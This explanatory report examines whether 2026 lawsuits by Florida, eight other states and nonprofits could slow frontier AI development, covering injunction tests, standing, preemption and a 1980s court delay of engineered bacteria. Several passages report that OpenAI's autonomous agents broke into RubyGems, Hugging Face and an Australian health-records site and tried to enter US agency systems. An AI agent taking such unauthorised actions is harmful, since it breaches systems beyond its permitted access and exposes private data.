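# Whether lawsuits against frontier AI developers slow development, and what delay would mean for preparedness

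## How a lawsuit could delay an AI model

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and the AI unit of SpaceX (Grok). In 2026 several states and nonprofit organisations in the United States asked courts to slow these companies down. Florida sued OpenAI in June. Eight more states followed on 14 October, each in its own courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). In November four nonprofits sued all five developers.

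These are halt suits, lawsuits that ask a court to stop or restrict the development of new models, not only to award money. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims by 13 November. OpenAI had meanwhile paused some of its training without a court order.

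People who favour lawsuits against frontier AI developers often hope that slower development would give governments and the public time to prepare. Whether a lawsuit can give them that time depends first on which part of a model's development it delays.

### The stages of a model's life

Developing a model starts with research. Staff test ideas about network design, data and training methods on small models, and keep those that look likely to work on large ones. The company keeps what it learns, whatever later happens to a particular model.

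In pretraining, a large neural network learns to predict what comes next in huge quantities of text and other data. This can take months on a large cluster of specialised chips, so restrictions on data or computing power can delay it. Lawsuits already involve both. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025) reports that writers including the journalist John Carreyrou accused six AI companies of training on pirated copies of their books. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over pollution from data centres belonging to xAI, which SpaceX now owns. RTTNews' *DOJ Backs SpaceX In NAACP Pollution Lawsuit Over xAI Data Centers* describes the federal government's attempt to have that case dismissed. Although neither suit concerns how capable the next model will be, losing access to data or electricity would hamper a company's pretraining.

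Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and the developer adjusts it according to how well it did. If training stops at this stage, the pretrained model remains intact, and the developer can resume from where it stopped.

Internal deployment is the developer's use of a model for its own work, including AI research, before or without public release. Engineers use the model to write code, and it may run experiments that help develop its successor. The nonprofits object to this research use in particular and want the court to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

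Developers usually release a model in two steps, first to selected customers or testers (a limited release) and then to the public (a general release). A delay at either step keeps the model from outsiders while the company's own staff continue to use it. This may widen the internal gap, which is the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and its best released model.

"Slowing AI" can mean delaying the development of a more capable model or delaying public access to one that already exists. Florida's case has moved from the second meaning towards the first. In the June complaint, the Florida Attorney General asked the court to find that the marketing, promotion, sale and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida harmed the public. All four happen at or after release. The state's September motion extended to the development of new models.

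The stages also overlap. A company may be pretraining one model while it tests another and sells a third. If a court blocked one stage, managers could move staff and chips to the others, and the overall delay could be much shorter than the period the order covered.

### Three routes to delay

A lawsuit could delay a model most directly through an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. A temporary restraining order briefly keeps matters as they are until the judge can hear both sides. A temporary or preliminary injunction applies while the court decides the case, and a permanent one comes with the final judgment. To win an order before the final judgment, a plaintiff generally has to persuade the judge that it will probably win the case and that waiting would cause harm that money could not repair.

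OpenAI has already lost one such fight. Cameo, a company that sells personalised videos, objected to OpenAI's use of the word "cameo" for a feature of its Sora video generator. The judge granted a short-term order on 21 November 2025 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause*, 2025). Twelve weeks later she granted a preliminary injunction after finding that Cameo was likely to prove infringement (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit*, 2026). The injunction restricted what OpenAI could call its features and did not concern the model behind them.

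In March 2026, Seth Brunell asked a Vermont court for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from altering its language model. The judge refused within a day, according to the Vermont Superior Court's *Entry Regarding Motion* (2026). Brunell was an individual seeking an order before OpenAI had answered, so his failure is weak evidence of how a state attorney general would fare.

Florida's case gives a better idea of the timetable. After the state sued in June, the two sides argued over whether the case belonged in federal court. Florida called OpenAI's arguments frivolous and an attempt to delay the litigation (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026). By 10 September a federal judge had sent the case back to state court for lack of jurisdiction (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). On 28 September the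 state asked the Highlands County circuit court for a temporary injunction. The proposed terms include a bar on new models without independent safety guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). About five months after the first complaint, no judge had decided whether OpenAI could go on developing models, though for most of that time Florida had not asked for a temporary order.

Florida and the nonprofits rely partly on public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety. Classic examples are a blocked road and a polluted river. The doctrine suits plaintiffs who want conduct to stop, because a court that finds a nuisance can order the defendant to end it. Florida's complaint defines nuisance broadly as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health", and OpenAI has a strong incentive to dispute its scope.

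A lawsuit can also cause delay without a court order, through its cost and the pressure it creates. A defendant that loses may have to pay damages to compensate for harm, and courts sometimes add punitive damages as punishment. States can also seek civil penalties. Florida asks for up to $10,000 per violation under its consumer protection law, so the total would depend heavily on how a court counted violations. For 100,000 violations, the maximum would be $1 billion. A lawsuit also brings lawyers' fees, takes up executives' time and could make internal messages evidence. In response, a company might run another round of safety tests before a release, or it might treat the lawsuit as a business expense and release the model on schedule.

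Many suits end in a settlement, in which the plaintiff drops its claims in return for money, changed conduct or both. State attorneys general reached a large settlement with Meta in August 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026) suggest in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that it may have encouraged them to bring the October suits. A defendant can also try to end a case early. In November OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss claims by survivors and victims' families over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that established law does not recognise such claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

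The sums grow when plaintiffs bring a class action, in which a few named people sue on behalf of a large group in the same position. The class action is "proposed" until a judge allows them to represent the group. In one proposed class action, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit over an alleged agreement to slow down, but they do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Litigation can therefore make a joint slowdown riskier for the companies while other plaintiffs demand one.

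The third route is a voluntary pause, in which a developer decides, without a court order, to stop some training, internal use or release for a time. A company can start or end a pause far faster than a court can act. The causes of a pause are often hard to determine. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) notes that OpenAI had already announced a pause in training its most capable models when Florida filed its September motion, so the filing did not prompt the announcement. However, Florida's June complaint was already on file by then, and it is much harder to tell whether that influenced the decision.

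### From a later release to better preparedness

Preparedness is the ability of governments, organisations and the public to prevent, withstand and respond to harm from more capable AI. For a lawsuit or a pause to improve it by way of delay, five things have to follow in turn:

1. The legal or voluntary action makes a developer release a model later than it would have done.
2. Research inside the company slows too.
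3. The frontier slows across all developers.
4. Governments and the public have more time before a given capability arrives.
5. They use that time, and preparedness improves.

A lawsuit may fail to produce a useful delay at any of several steps. A judge may refuse the order, or the company may pay and continue development. The company may also delay a release but keep using the model to build the next one. Rivals may go ahead, since an injunction ordinarily binds the parties to the case, not their competitors. Even an industry-wide slowdown may be temporary if developers keep accumulating chips and ideas and then catch up. Governments may also fail to use the extra time to prepare.

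A delay at one step can also cause a shorter delay at the next. A six-month delay to a release might set the company's research back by only a few weeks, and the frontier by less than that if a competitor is close behind. The length of the release delay is therefore an upper estimate of the extra time the public gets to prepare, and it may be much too high.

A lawsuit could also have effects without following the whole chain. An order against research would act directly on the second link, without first delaying a release. A later release could lengthen the adaptation buffer (the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability) even if research never slowed. A trial could also bring out documents that help regulators, without delaying anything. These effects may matter, but they are separate from the claim that lawsuits slow AI development.

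### Counterfactual delay

Counterfactual delay is how much later something happened than it would have without the lawsuit or pause. Nobody can observe when it would have happened otherwise.

Suppose a developer would release a model on 1 June if nobody sued. In March someone sues, the company's lawyers insist on extra tests, and the model comes out on 1 July. The suit delayed the release by 30 days, even though a newspaper could truthfully report that the company released its model despite the lawsuit. Now suppose that engineers had also found a fault that would have taken until 20 June to fix anyway. The public would see the same events, but the suit would have delayed the release by only 11 days, because the model would have come out on 20 June without it.

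A lawsuit may have delayed a model even if the company went on to release it, and a postponement after a lawsuit may have had another cause. Measuring any delay requires an estimate of when the company would have released the model without the suit. That estimate could come from a schedule the company set before the suit, its usual interval between models, or the release timing of similar companies that were not sued. Each of these can mislead. Companies often miss their own schedules, and a rival may slow down because it fears being sued next.

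Release dates are also a poor measure of how much better a model is, since a developer can ship a minor update on time and give it a new name. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a more useful measure of pace. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standardised tests, for example of mathematics or programming) into a single score. The method estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, which makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. Only differences between scores are meaningful. If the best score had been rising by a point a month and then fell two points below that trend, the frontier would be about two months behind.

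That shortfall would not by itself show that lawsuits caused a two-month delay, because progress can slow for other reasons, such as a shortage of chips. The index also leaves out powerful models that companies keep to themselves, because Epoch can score only models for which it has results. A growing gap between internal and released models could therefore look like a slowdown.

### The main cases of 2026

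The table lists the main cases that were active in 2026, with the latest reported status of each.

| Plaintiff | Defendant | Court | Filed | What is asked | Status and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | OpenAI, Sam Altman | Highlands County Circuit Court, Florida | June 2026 | Damages, penalties and injunctions, including one on new models without independent guardrails | Motion for temporary injunction pending, mid-November 2026 | Hindustan Times |
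| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | OpenAI | A state court in each state | 14 October 2026 | Penalties; a bar on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure their alignment with human values | Complaints filed, 4 December 2026 | Taylor and colleagues |
| Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, The Alliance for Secure AI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI unit | San Francisco Superior Court | 12 November 2026 | A bar on developing or deploying more capable models | No ruling and no response from defendants, 13 November 2026 | Bot Mutiny |
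| Four subscribers, for a proposed class | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI unit | US District Court, Northern District of California | 18 September 2026 | A finding that an alleged agreement to slow down broke antitrust law | Complaint filed, 19 September 2026 | Huamani |
| A mother and two children, for a proposed class | OpenAI | US District Court, Northern District of California | 13 October 2026 | Relief over the collection of children's data | Complaint filed, 18 October 2026 | Bernard and Hendrix |
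| Four private plaintiffs, in separate suits | OpenAI | San Francisco Superior Court | 14 October 2026 | Relief for alleged harm from OpenAI's products | Expected to join a coordinated state proceeding, 18 October 2026 | Bernard and Hendrix |
| Survivors and families, Florida State University shooting | OpenAI | Federal court in Florida | Before late November 2026 | Liability for the 2025 shooting | OpenAI's request for dismissal reported, 25 November 2026 | Mathur-Ashton |
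| Cameo | OpenAI | US District Court, Northern District of California | 2025 | An end to the use of the name "cameo" | Preliminary injunction granted, 14 February 2026 | Bloomberg Law |
| Seth Brunell | OpenAI | Vermont Superior Court | March 2026 | An emergency order against altering a language model | Emergency motions denied, 5 March 2026 | Vermont Superior Court |

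## Lawsuits that ask courts to stop development

News and legal coverage up to 4 December 2026 reported no ruling in any of the three groups of suits seeking a halt, which were brought by Florida, the eight other states and the nonprofits. The plaintiffs cite many of the same facts but seek orders that would interrupt different stages of a model's life cycle.

### Florida v. OpenAI

Florida's June lawsuit dealt mainly with ChatGPT as a consumer product. The state's Attorney General brought ten counts against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four allege violations of the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and the rest allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. The state asked for permanent orders on children's data, misleading safety claims and the unlawful practices it alleged. It did not specifically ask the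 court to stop the development of new models.

Florida made that request on 28 September, in a motion for a temporary injunction. The state wants OpenAI barred from developing any AI model "without independent third-party guardrails and approval", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) lists the motion's requests about the existing product, which include making OpenAI keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, warn users of the risks at each login and stop the chatbot from using first-person language. Only the order on new models would affect development. It could apply from the start of pretraining, but OpenAI could continue once an outside body had approved its safeguards.

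Between June and September, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) became a public scandal. The state cites a May attack on RubyGems, a service for programmers; an agent's unauthorised access in June to an Australian government website holding private healthcare information; and a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI learned of the June breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. By 25 September the company had disclosed several dozen more incidents, including attempts to break into systems at the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

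In response, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri cited the company's pause in training, which he said would end only when the company was confident in additional safeguards. He added that OpenAI wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

When OpenAI earlier tried to move the case to federal court, it had to show that the case raised a question of federal law. Federal courts can also hear disputes between citizens of different states, but a state does not count as a citizen for this purpose. OpenAI relied on Florida's references to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal statute, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida replied that it cited the statute only to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair under state law.

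About 100 days after Florida sued, the federal judge sent the case back to state court and rejected an argument based on complete preemption, according to Mealey's. Under that rare doctrine, a federal law takes over a field so fully that courts treat any state claim in it as a federal one. OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides particular claims.

### The eight state suits of 14 October

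The eight states that sued in October have the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in their complaints. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about a harmful product and collecting children's data without proper consent, but they also cite the rogue agents. Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which is closer to a claim about development because testing can happen before release.

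The states suing OpenAI want the courts to bar it from developing self-improving AI models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A self-improving model is, roughly, one that can make itself or its successor more capable. Such an order would mainly affect research and internal deployment, so it could slow progress more than a ban on releases. OpenAI might be free to train and sell an ordinary model but not to use it to run the experiments that lead to the next one.

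Nine state courts, including Florida's, will now consider many of the same claims, which gives the states several chances to obtain an order. If each court had an independent 5% chance of restricting development, the chance that at least one would do so would be 37%. In practice, the complaints share so much text that a legal flaw in one would probably weaken the others, making the combined chance lower.

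### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

The nonprofits' case, *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*, is broader. The plaintiffs want an order barring all five developers from further developing products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Read literally, this would stop pretraining and RL training. They also want a ban on autonomous AI research, which would restrict internal deployment.

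Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs, describes the aim more narrowly in the full title of *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), which refers to systems "that Proliferate Bioweapons and Cyberattacks". A judge would have to decide whether that phrase limits the ban or is how the plaintiffs describe all advanced AI. Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other four companies did not immediately respond.

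The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Under the word "unlawful", a plaintiff can treat a breach of almost any other law as unfair competition. Because California defines public nuisance by statute, the nonprofits can argue that developing AI the companies cannot control is a public nuisance and therefore unlawful, and that a judge may stop it.

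Suing under the Unfair Competition Law gives the nonprofits two advantages. First, they must show a loss of money or property, whereas a private plaintiff who sues directly over a public nuisance must show a special injury, different in kind from the public's. Second, the law allows an order against anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so the nonprofits need not wait for a dangerous model to exist. However, they cannot recover damages under that law.

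The nonprofits still have to establish the nuisance. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld nuisance liability against three companies over lead paint. The companies or their predecessors had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. The nonprofits similarly argue that the developers "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. But the lead paint was already on people's walls, whereas the worst harm in the nonprofits' case would come from models that nobody has built yet.

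California judges may also decline an Unfair Competition Law claim if granting it would require them to regulate a complex industry. The developers will probably argue that this claim would, particularly as California has already passed a law on the most advanced models. The nonprofits can reply that the legislature did not authorise companies to create a nuisance when it set rules for them.

### Whether the nonprofits can sue

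Standing is the right to bring a particular claim. Since 2004, a private plaintiff suing under the Unfair Competition Law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the unfair practice. None of the four nonprofits has obviously lost either because of AI development.

*California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) allows an organisation to sue without having lost sales or payments, if it spent resources responding to a practice that threatened a genuine mission it already had. The association, which represents doctors, objected to the insurer Aetna's policy of discouraging referrals to doctors outside its network. Its only loss was the working time its staff had spent investigating the policy and advising doctors about it, which the California Supreme Court held could be enough. Money spent on the lawsuit or on preparing it does not count.

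Groups that already worked on AI or children's safety online can probably point to staff time of this kind, but they may find it harder to tie that time to the practice they want stopped. Hours spent advising parents about ChatGPT would support a claim about ChatGPT, but the developers can say that no one has yet had to spend anything on a model still in training. Time spent responding to escaped agents would be better evidence, because some of those incidents happened during training or testing. Only one of the four plaintiffs needs standing for the case to go ahead.

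The nonprofits would have a weaker position in federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot give itself standing simply by spending money to oppose something. If the developers moved the case to federal court and the judge found no standing, the judge would ordinarily have to return it to the state court. The move could still delay the plaintiffs by months, as Florida's experience suggests. In a similar dispute, a federal judge in March 2026 returned Reddit's suit against Anthropic, over the company's use of Reddit users' posts, to a California court (Weld, 2026, *Reddit's AI Scraping Suit Sent Back To State Court*).

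### The tests for an injunction

A Florida judge ordinarily requires four things before granting a temporary injunction: a substantial likelihood that the plaintiff will win, irreparable harm without the order, no adequate remedy in money, and a benefit to the public interest. Federal judges also weigh the hardship to each side. California judges consider how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial and which side would suffer more in the meantime from a wrong decision. Strength on one factor can make up for weakness on the other, but the plaintiff needs at least some prospect of winning.

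Likelihood of success is a problem for Florida because its strongest claims do not naturally support the order it wants on new models. By comparing OpenAI's advertisements about safety with the company's own disclosures, the state may well persuade a judge that some of the advertisements were deceptive, but the obvious remedy is to stop the advertisements. The consumer protection law applies to "trade or commerce", which includes advertising, offering and distributing a product or service. OpenAI can argue that training an unreleased model is none of these. To prove an unfair practice, Florida must also show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided, but consumers have not yet used a model that is still in training.

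Florida's best reply is that AI agents have already harmed outsiders during training, without any release. That argument fits public nuisance better than consumer law, since the harm did not come from a sale. The state also accuses OpenAI of designing a dangerous product without adequate safety testing, which does concern development. But Florida also says in its complaint that OpenAI could have used safer designs "while still producing a generative AI chatbot". A judge who accepted this might order OpenAI to redesign ChatGPT but let it keep building models.

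Florida argues that it does not have to prove irreparable harm. It says that when the state enforces a law that expressly provides for injunctions, it need only show a substantial likelihood of success, as WPTV reports. Florida appeal courts have accepted versions of this argument in more ordinary enforcement cases, on the reasoning that the legislature has already decided that breaking the law harms the public. If the judge agrees, Florida will not have to prove that a catastrophe is likely, but it must still show that developing models without outside approval probably breaks the law.

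The nonprofits are private plaintiffs and have no such shortcut. They have evidence that further break-ins by AI agents are quite likely, but money can repair much of the damage from a break-in. They also have evidence of a risk of human extinction, which would be irreparable, but nobody can prove that it is likely. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that irreparable harm has to be likely, not merely possible. State courts can set their own tests, but judges there are also generally reluctant to act on speculation. Judges are similarly cautious about stopping a nuisance before it happens, and traditionally want proof that the harm is highly probable.

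The developers' own risk estimates do not settle whether harm is likely enough to justify a temporary injunction. CBS News reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes. An Anthropic employee quoted in Florida's motion put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. But a temporary injunction only protects against harm before the final judgment. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the chance of extinction in the first two years would be about 2%. A court would not ordinarily call an event with a 2% chance "likely", though most people would think a 2% chance of extinction intolerable.

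The plaintiffs have some good answers to this. The risk may not be evenly spread, and a model trained next year could cause harm long afterwards. Under California's combined test, a harm's severity can offset some doubt about its probability. The plaintiffs can also focus on harms between a repairable break-in and extinction, such as a leak of private medical records. Such a leak has already come close to happening, and money would be a poor remedy for it.

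Earlier plaintiffs had less evidence than the 2026 plaintiffs, who can point to actual break-ins, some of which OpenAI itself has disclosed. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Hawaii resident described asking a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI demonstrated safety measures. Another complaint against OpenAI, reported by Courthouse News, relied on experts who compared the risk to humanity with that of the Manhattan Project.

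The balance of hardships would depend on how long the order lasted and whom it covered. OpenAI could argue that a halt would cause it irreparable harm too, because it could lose customers to rivals and might never win them back. Florida can answer that the company had already voluntarily stopped training its most capable models, so an order would at first do it little harm. That argument would weaken as soon as OpenAI was ready to resume training.

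The public interest includes the benefits people would lose if models were delayed, as well as the harm they would avoid. California judges presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant when a public authority shows that it will probably win under a law that provides for injunctions. The nonprofits cannot use this presumption either. They would have to persuade the judge that halting development would serve the public better than continuing it, on a subject where state and federal officials openly disagree.

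### Executives who have asked to be slowed

The plaintiffs' strongest argument rests on statements by the people they are suing. In a passage of its motion quoted by Stan, Florida calls this a rare case in which "the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed" the injunction. Altman told the United Nations Security Council on 23 September that AI companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that humans can keep them under control. Paul Christiano, OpenAI's newest board member, wrote that he did not think the company was on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, invited Altman to join the request if he "meant what he said about slowing down", according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*.

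A plaintiff can generally use a defendant's own statements as evidence against it, and these help show that OpenAI knew of the danger. They also weaken any claim of hardship, because Altman would find it awkward to testify that a rule he recommended to the Security Council would do his company unbearable damage.

The quotations do much less to show that OpenAI has broken the law. An executive can believe both that AI development is dangerous and that his company complies with Florida law. Opinions about the future are also weak evidence of what will happen, especially if the speaker has no method that a court could check. Some of the quotations are old. CBS News dates Altman's remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" to 2015, the year OpenAI was founded.

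Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, have supported a slowdown across the industry, whereas Florida would restrict only OpenAI. A company can consistently favour limits on every developer and object to being the only one restricted. The nonprofits largely avoid this objection by suing five developers together, although the order they seek would still not cover developers in other countries.

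OpenAI might argue that its voluntary pause makes an emergency order unnecessary. Judges are often sceptical of this argument, because a defendant that stopped voluntarily is free to start again. OpenAI has said that it will resume when it is confident in its safeguards, and Florida argues that someone else should make that judgment. Florida probably has the better argument on this issue, but it still needs a legal claim that entitles it to demand outside approval.

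### State courts and a national industry

OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco and develops its models mostly outside Florida. Florida argues that its courts have power over the company because ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. That probably lets a judge decide how OpenAI treats those users, but the judge's power over what the company trains in California is less clear. The US Constitution limits a state's power to control business conducted wholly elsewhere, and Florida itself asked in June for an end to the unlawful practices "in the State of Florida".

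States can affect business elsewhere through rules about local sales. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though most of the farms were in other states. Florida might similarly ask for a ban on offering new models in Florida unless an independent body had approved them. This would be easier to defend than a restriction on development, but it would only restrict release, so OpenAI could keep training while it sold the model in the other 49 states.

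This is less of a problem for the nonprofits. Four of the five companies they sued are headquartered in California, so a California court would mostly be dealing with conduct in its own state. The fifth, SpaceX, is based in Texas and could raise the same objection that OpenAI raises in Florida.

Federal policy opposes both kinds of suit. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 different state ones, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. An executive order of this kind does not cancel state law. Developers would have to rely on preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and identify a federal statute, or a rule made under one, that conflicts with the court order a plaintiff wants. The children's privacy statute might help OpenAI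 with some claims about data, but it does not address whether a company may train a more capable model.

The developers could argue that a state injunction would interfere with the federal government's own process for deciding which models companies can release. *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, by the campaign group Protect Democracy, says that this process has no basis in legislation or other legal authority. If that is right, the process is a poor basis for preemption. The developers would have a stronger argument if Congress passed a national standard that excluded state claims, which it could do while these cases were still in progress.

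### Free speech

Developers can argue that software and a model's answers are speech. On this view, an order that stops a model before anyone can use it is a prior restraint, a ban on speech in advance, which American courts very rarely allow. xAI (2026) took a similar approach in a Colorado federal court, opening its complaint with the claim that whoever controls the dominant models can alter what people accept as true.

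The plaintiffs can reply that they are regulating conduct, such as an agent breaking into a server, rather than speech. A requirement for independent safeguards could apply regardless of the opinions a model expressed. Florida's order on new models may be easier to defend on this ground than its request to stop ChatGPT from using first-person language, which directly restricts words.

In August 2025 a federal judge denied Uthmeier's request for a temporary injunction ordering Snapchat to exclude children, finding that the Florida law behind the request was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025). Florida has since won a court ruling that allows a social media ban for minors, so the Snapchat decision is a weak guide to how its case against OpenAI will end. The decision does illustrate that a state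 cannot get an injunction by presuming irreparable harm if it is probably wrong on the law.

### What would count as compliance

A company has to be able to tell from an injunction what it may not do. Florida's civil procedure rules require a judge to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, and courts elsewhere follow similar principles. All three proposed orders would need substantial revision to meet this standard.

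In Florida's version, the judge would have to decide who counts as independent, what the guardrails must prevent and what happens if two reviewers disagree. He would also have to define "new model", because OpenAI regularly adjusts its existing models and it is unclear whether a small update would count. If the order covered every update, it could prevent OpenAI from fixing safety faults. If it covered only models trained from scratch, OpenAI could still make an old model much more capable through further reinforcement learning.

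The eight states' condition is harder still, because there is no accepted way to ensure that a model is aligned with human values, or accepted list of which values would count. If a court read the condition strictly, OpenAI could never satisfy it and the order would amount to a permanent ban, but under a loose reading the company could write a report on its own tests and continue development. "Self-improving" is also unclear, because engineers already use AI to write code for later models. A judge would have to decide how much human direction takes a model outside the ban.

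Judges can address these problems. They often narrow a plaintiff's wording, and they can appoint an expert to supervise a technical order. They could borrow a definition from legislation, such as the threshold in California's law on frontier models of 10^26 computing operations in training, which engineers can check. They could also replace "ensure" with a list of named tests. But each change of this kind makes the order easier to obey, and if a developer can comply within a few weeks, the order will delay it by no more than that.

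### After a judge grants an order

A plaintiff who wins a temporary injunction often has to post a bond, which compensates the defendant if a court later finds that the order was wrong. A Florida judge can excuse the state from this requirement, but in California the nonprofits would normally have to post a bond. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge estimated the developers' losses from a six-month halt at $1 billion. The nonprofits would then need someone to guarantee that sum. They could ask for a lower amount, but the risk may deter them from requesting a temporary order at all.

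The developers could appeal without waiting for a trial. They would also ask for a stay, which suspends the order during the appeal. In Florida, OpenAI would have to persuade the trial judge or the appeal court to grant one. Under an unusual California rule, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that requires a defendant to do something new, but usually not one that forbids an act. An order to stop developing models seems to be the second kind. The developers would probably argue that shutting down a training run or submitting to outside approval is a new obligation. If they were right, the order would have no effect until the appeal ended.

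If a company disobeyed an order in force, the judge could hold it in contempt. In Florida, the judge can set daily fines to compel obedience and take the company's wealth into account. In California, the standard penalty for contempt is a fine of up to $1,000 and up to five days in jail for each act. Public prosecutors there can also seek up to $6,000 a day, or about $2.2 million over a year, for deliberate and continuing breaches of an order under the Unfair Competition Law. A frontier developer could easily afford that, so the threat of jail and the public embarrassment of defying a court would probably matter more to its executives.

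The plaintiffs would have to discover the breach first. A ban on advertising is easy to police because anyone can see the advertisements, but training and internal research happen on private computers, and outsiders may learn of them only from a whistleblower, a court-appointed monitor or the release of the finished model. Florida could also struggle to have a temporary order enforced in California, since the constitutional duty to honour another state's judgments applies mainly to final ones.

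The order might arrive too late. By 4 December, Florida's motion had been before the court for 67 days, and an appeal would follow if the court granted it. Unless the nonprofits obtain a preliminary injunction, they will have to wait for a final judgment, which could take years. By then, the models that worried them in November 2026 may be finished and in use.

For now, a partial victory for Florida looks more likely than a halt to development. A judge could restrict the advertisements and children's access to ChatGPT, where the state's evidence and powers are strongest, but refuse or postpone the order on new models. Despite that loss, OpenAI could resume training whenever it chose.

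## When courts delayed other technologies

American courts have occasionally delayed new technologies by months or years. They held up nuclear power plants in 1971, genetically engineered bacteria in 1984 and genetically engineered alfalfa in 2007. In 2008 a court dismissed a lawsuit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that the plaintiffs feared might destroy the Earth.

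The plaintiffs in all four cases relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it. An agency can begin with a short environmental assessment. If the assessment suggests that the effects may be significant, the agency must write a full environmental impact statement, which can take years. NEPA does not forbid harmful projects. A plaintiff wins by showing that an agency skipped the study or did it badly, and the project may then have to wait until the agency does it properly.

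### Engineered bacteria, 1983 to 1987

Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, plant scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, removed a gene from common bacteria that help frost form on leaves. They hoped the altered bacteria would crowd out the natural ones and protect crops. Because the university received federal money for genetic research, the scientists needed permission from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to test the bacteria outdoors. NIH approved a test at Tulelake, near the Oregon border, in June 1983. Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who led the Foundation on Economic Trends, and other campaigners sued in September.

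Lindow was ready to start in October 1983, but he and his colleagues put the test off until spring when Rifkin threatened to seek an injunction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Who Will Regulate It, and How?* (1985). The first seven months of delay therefore came without a court order. The new date was about 25 May 1984. Judge John Sirica stopped the test nine days before that with a preliminary injunction, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984). (The order bears the date 16 May, although the appeal judges later gave it as 18 May.)

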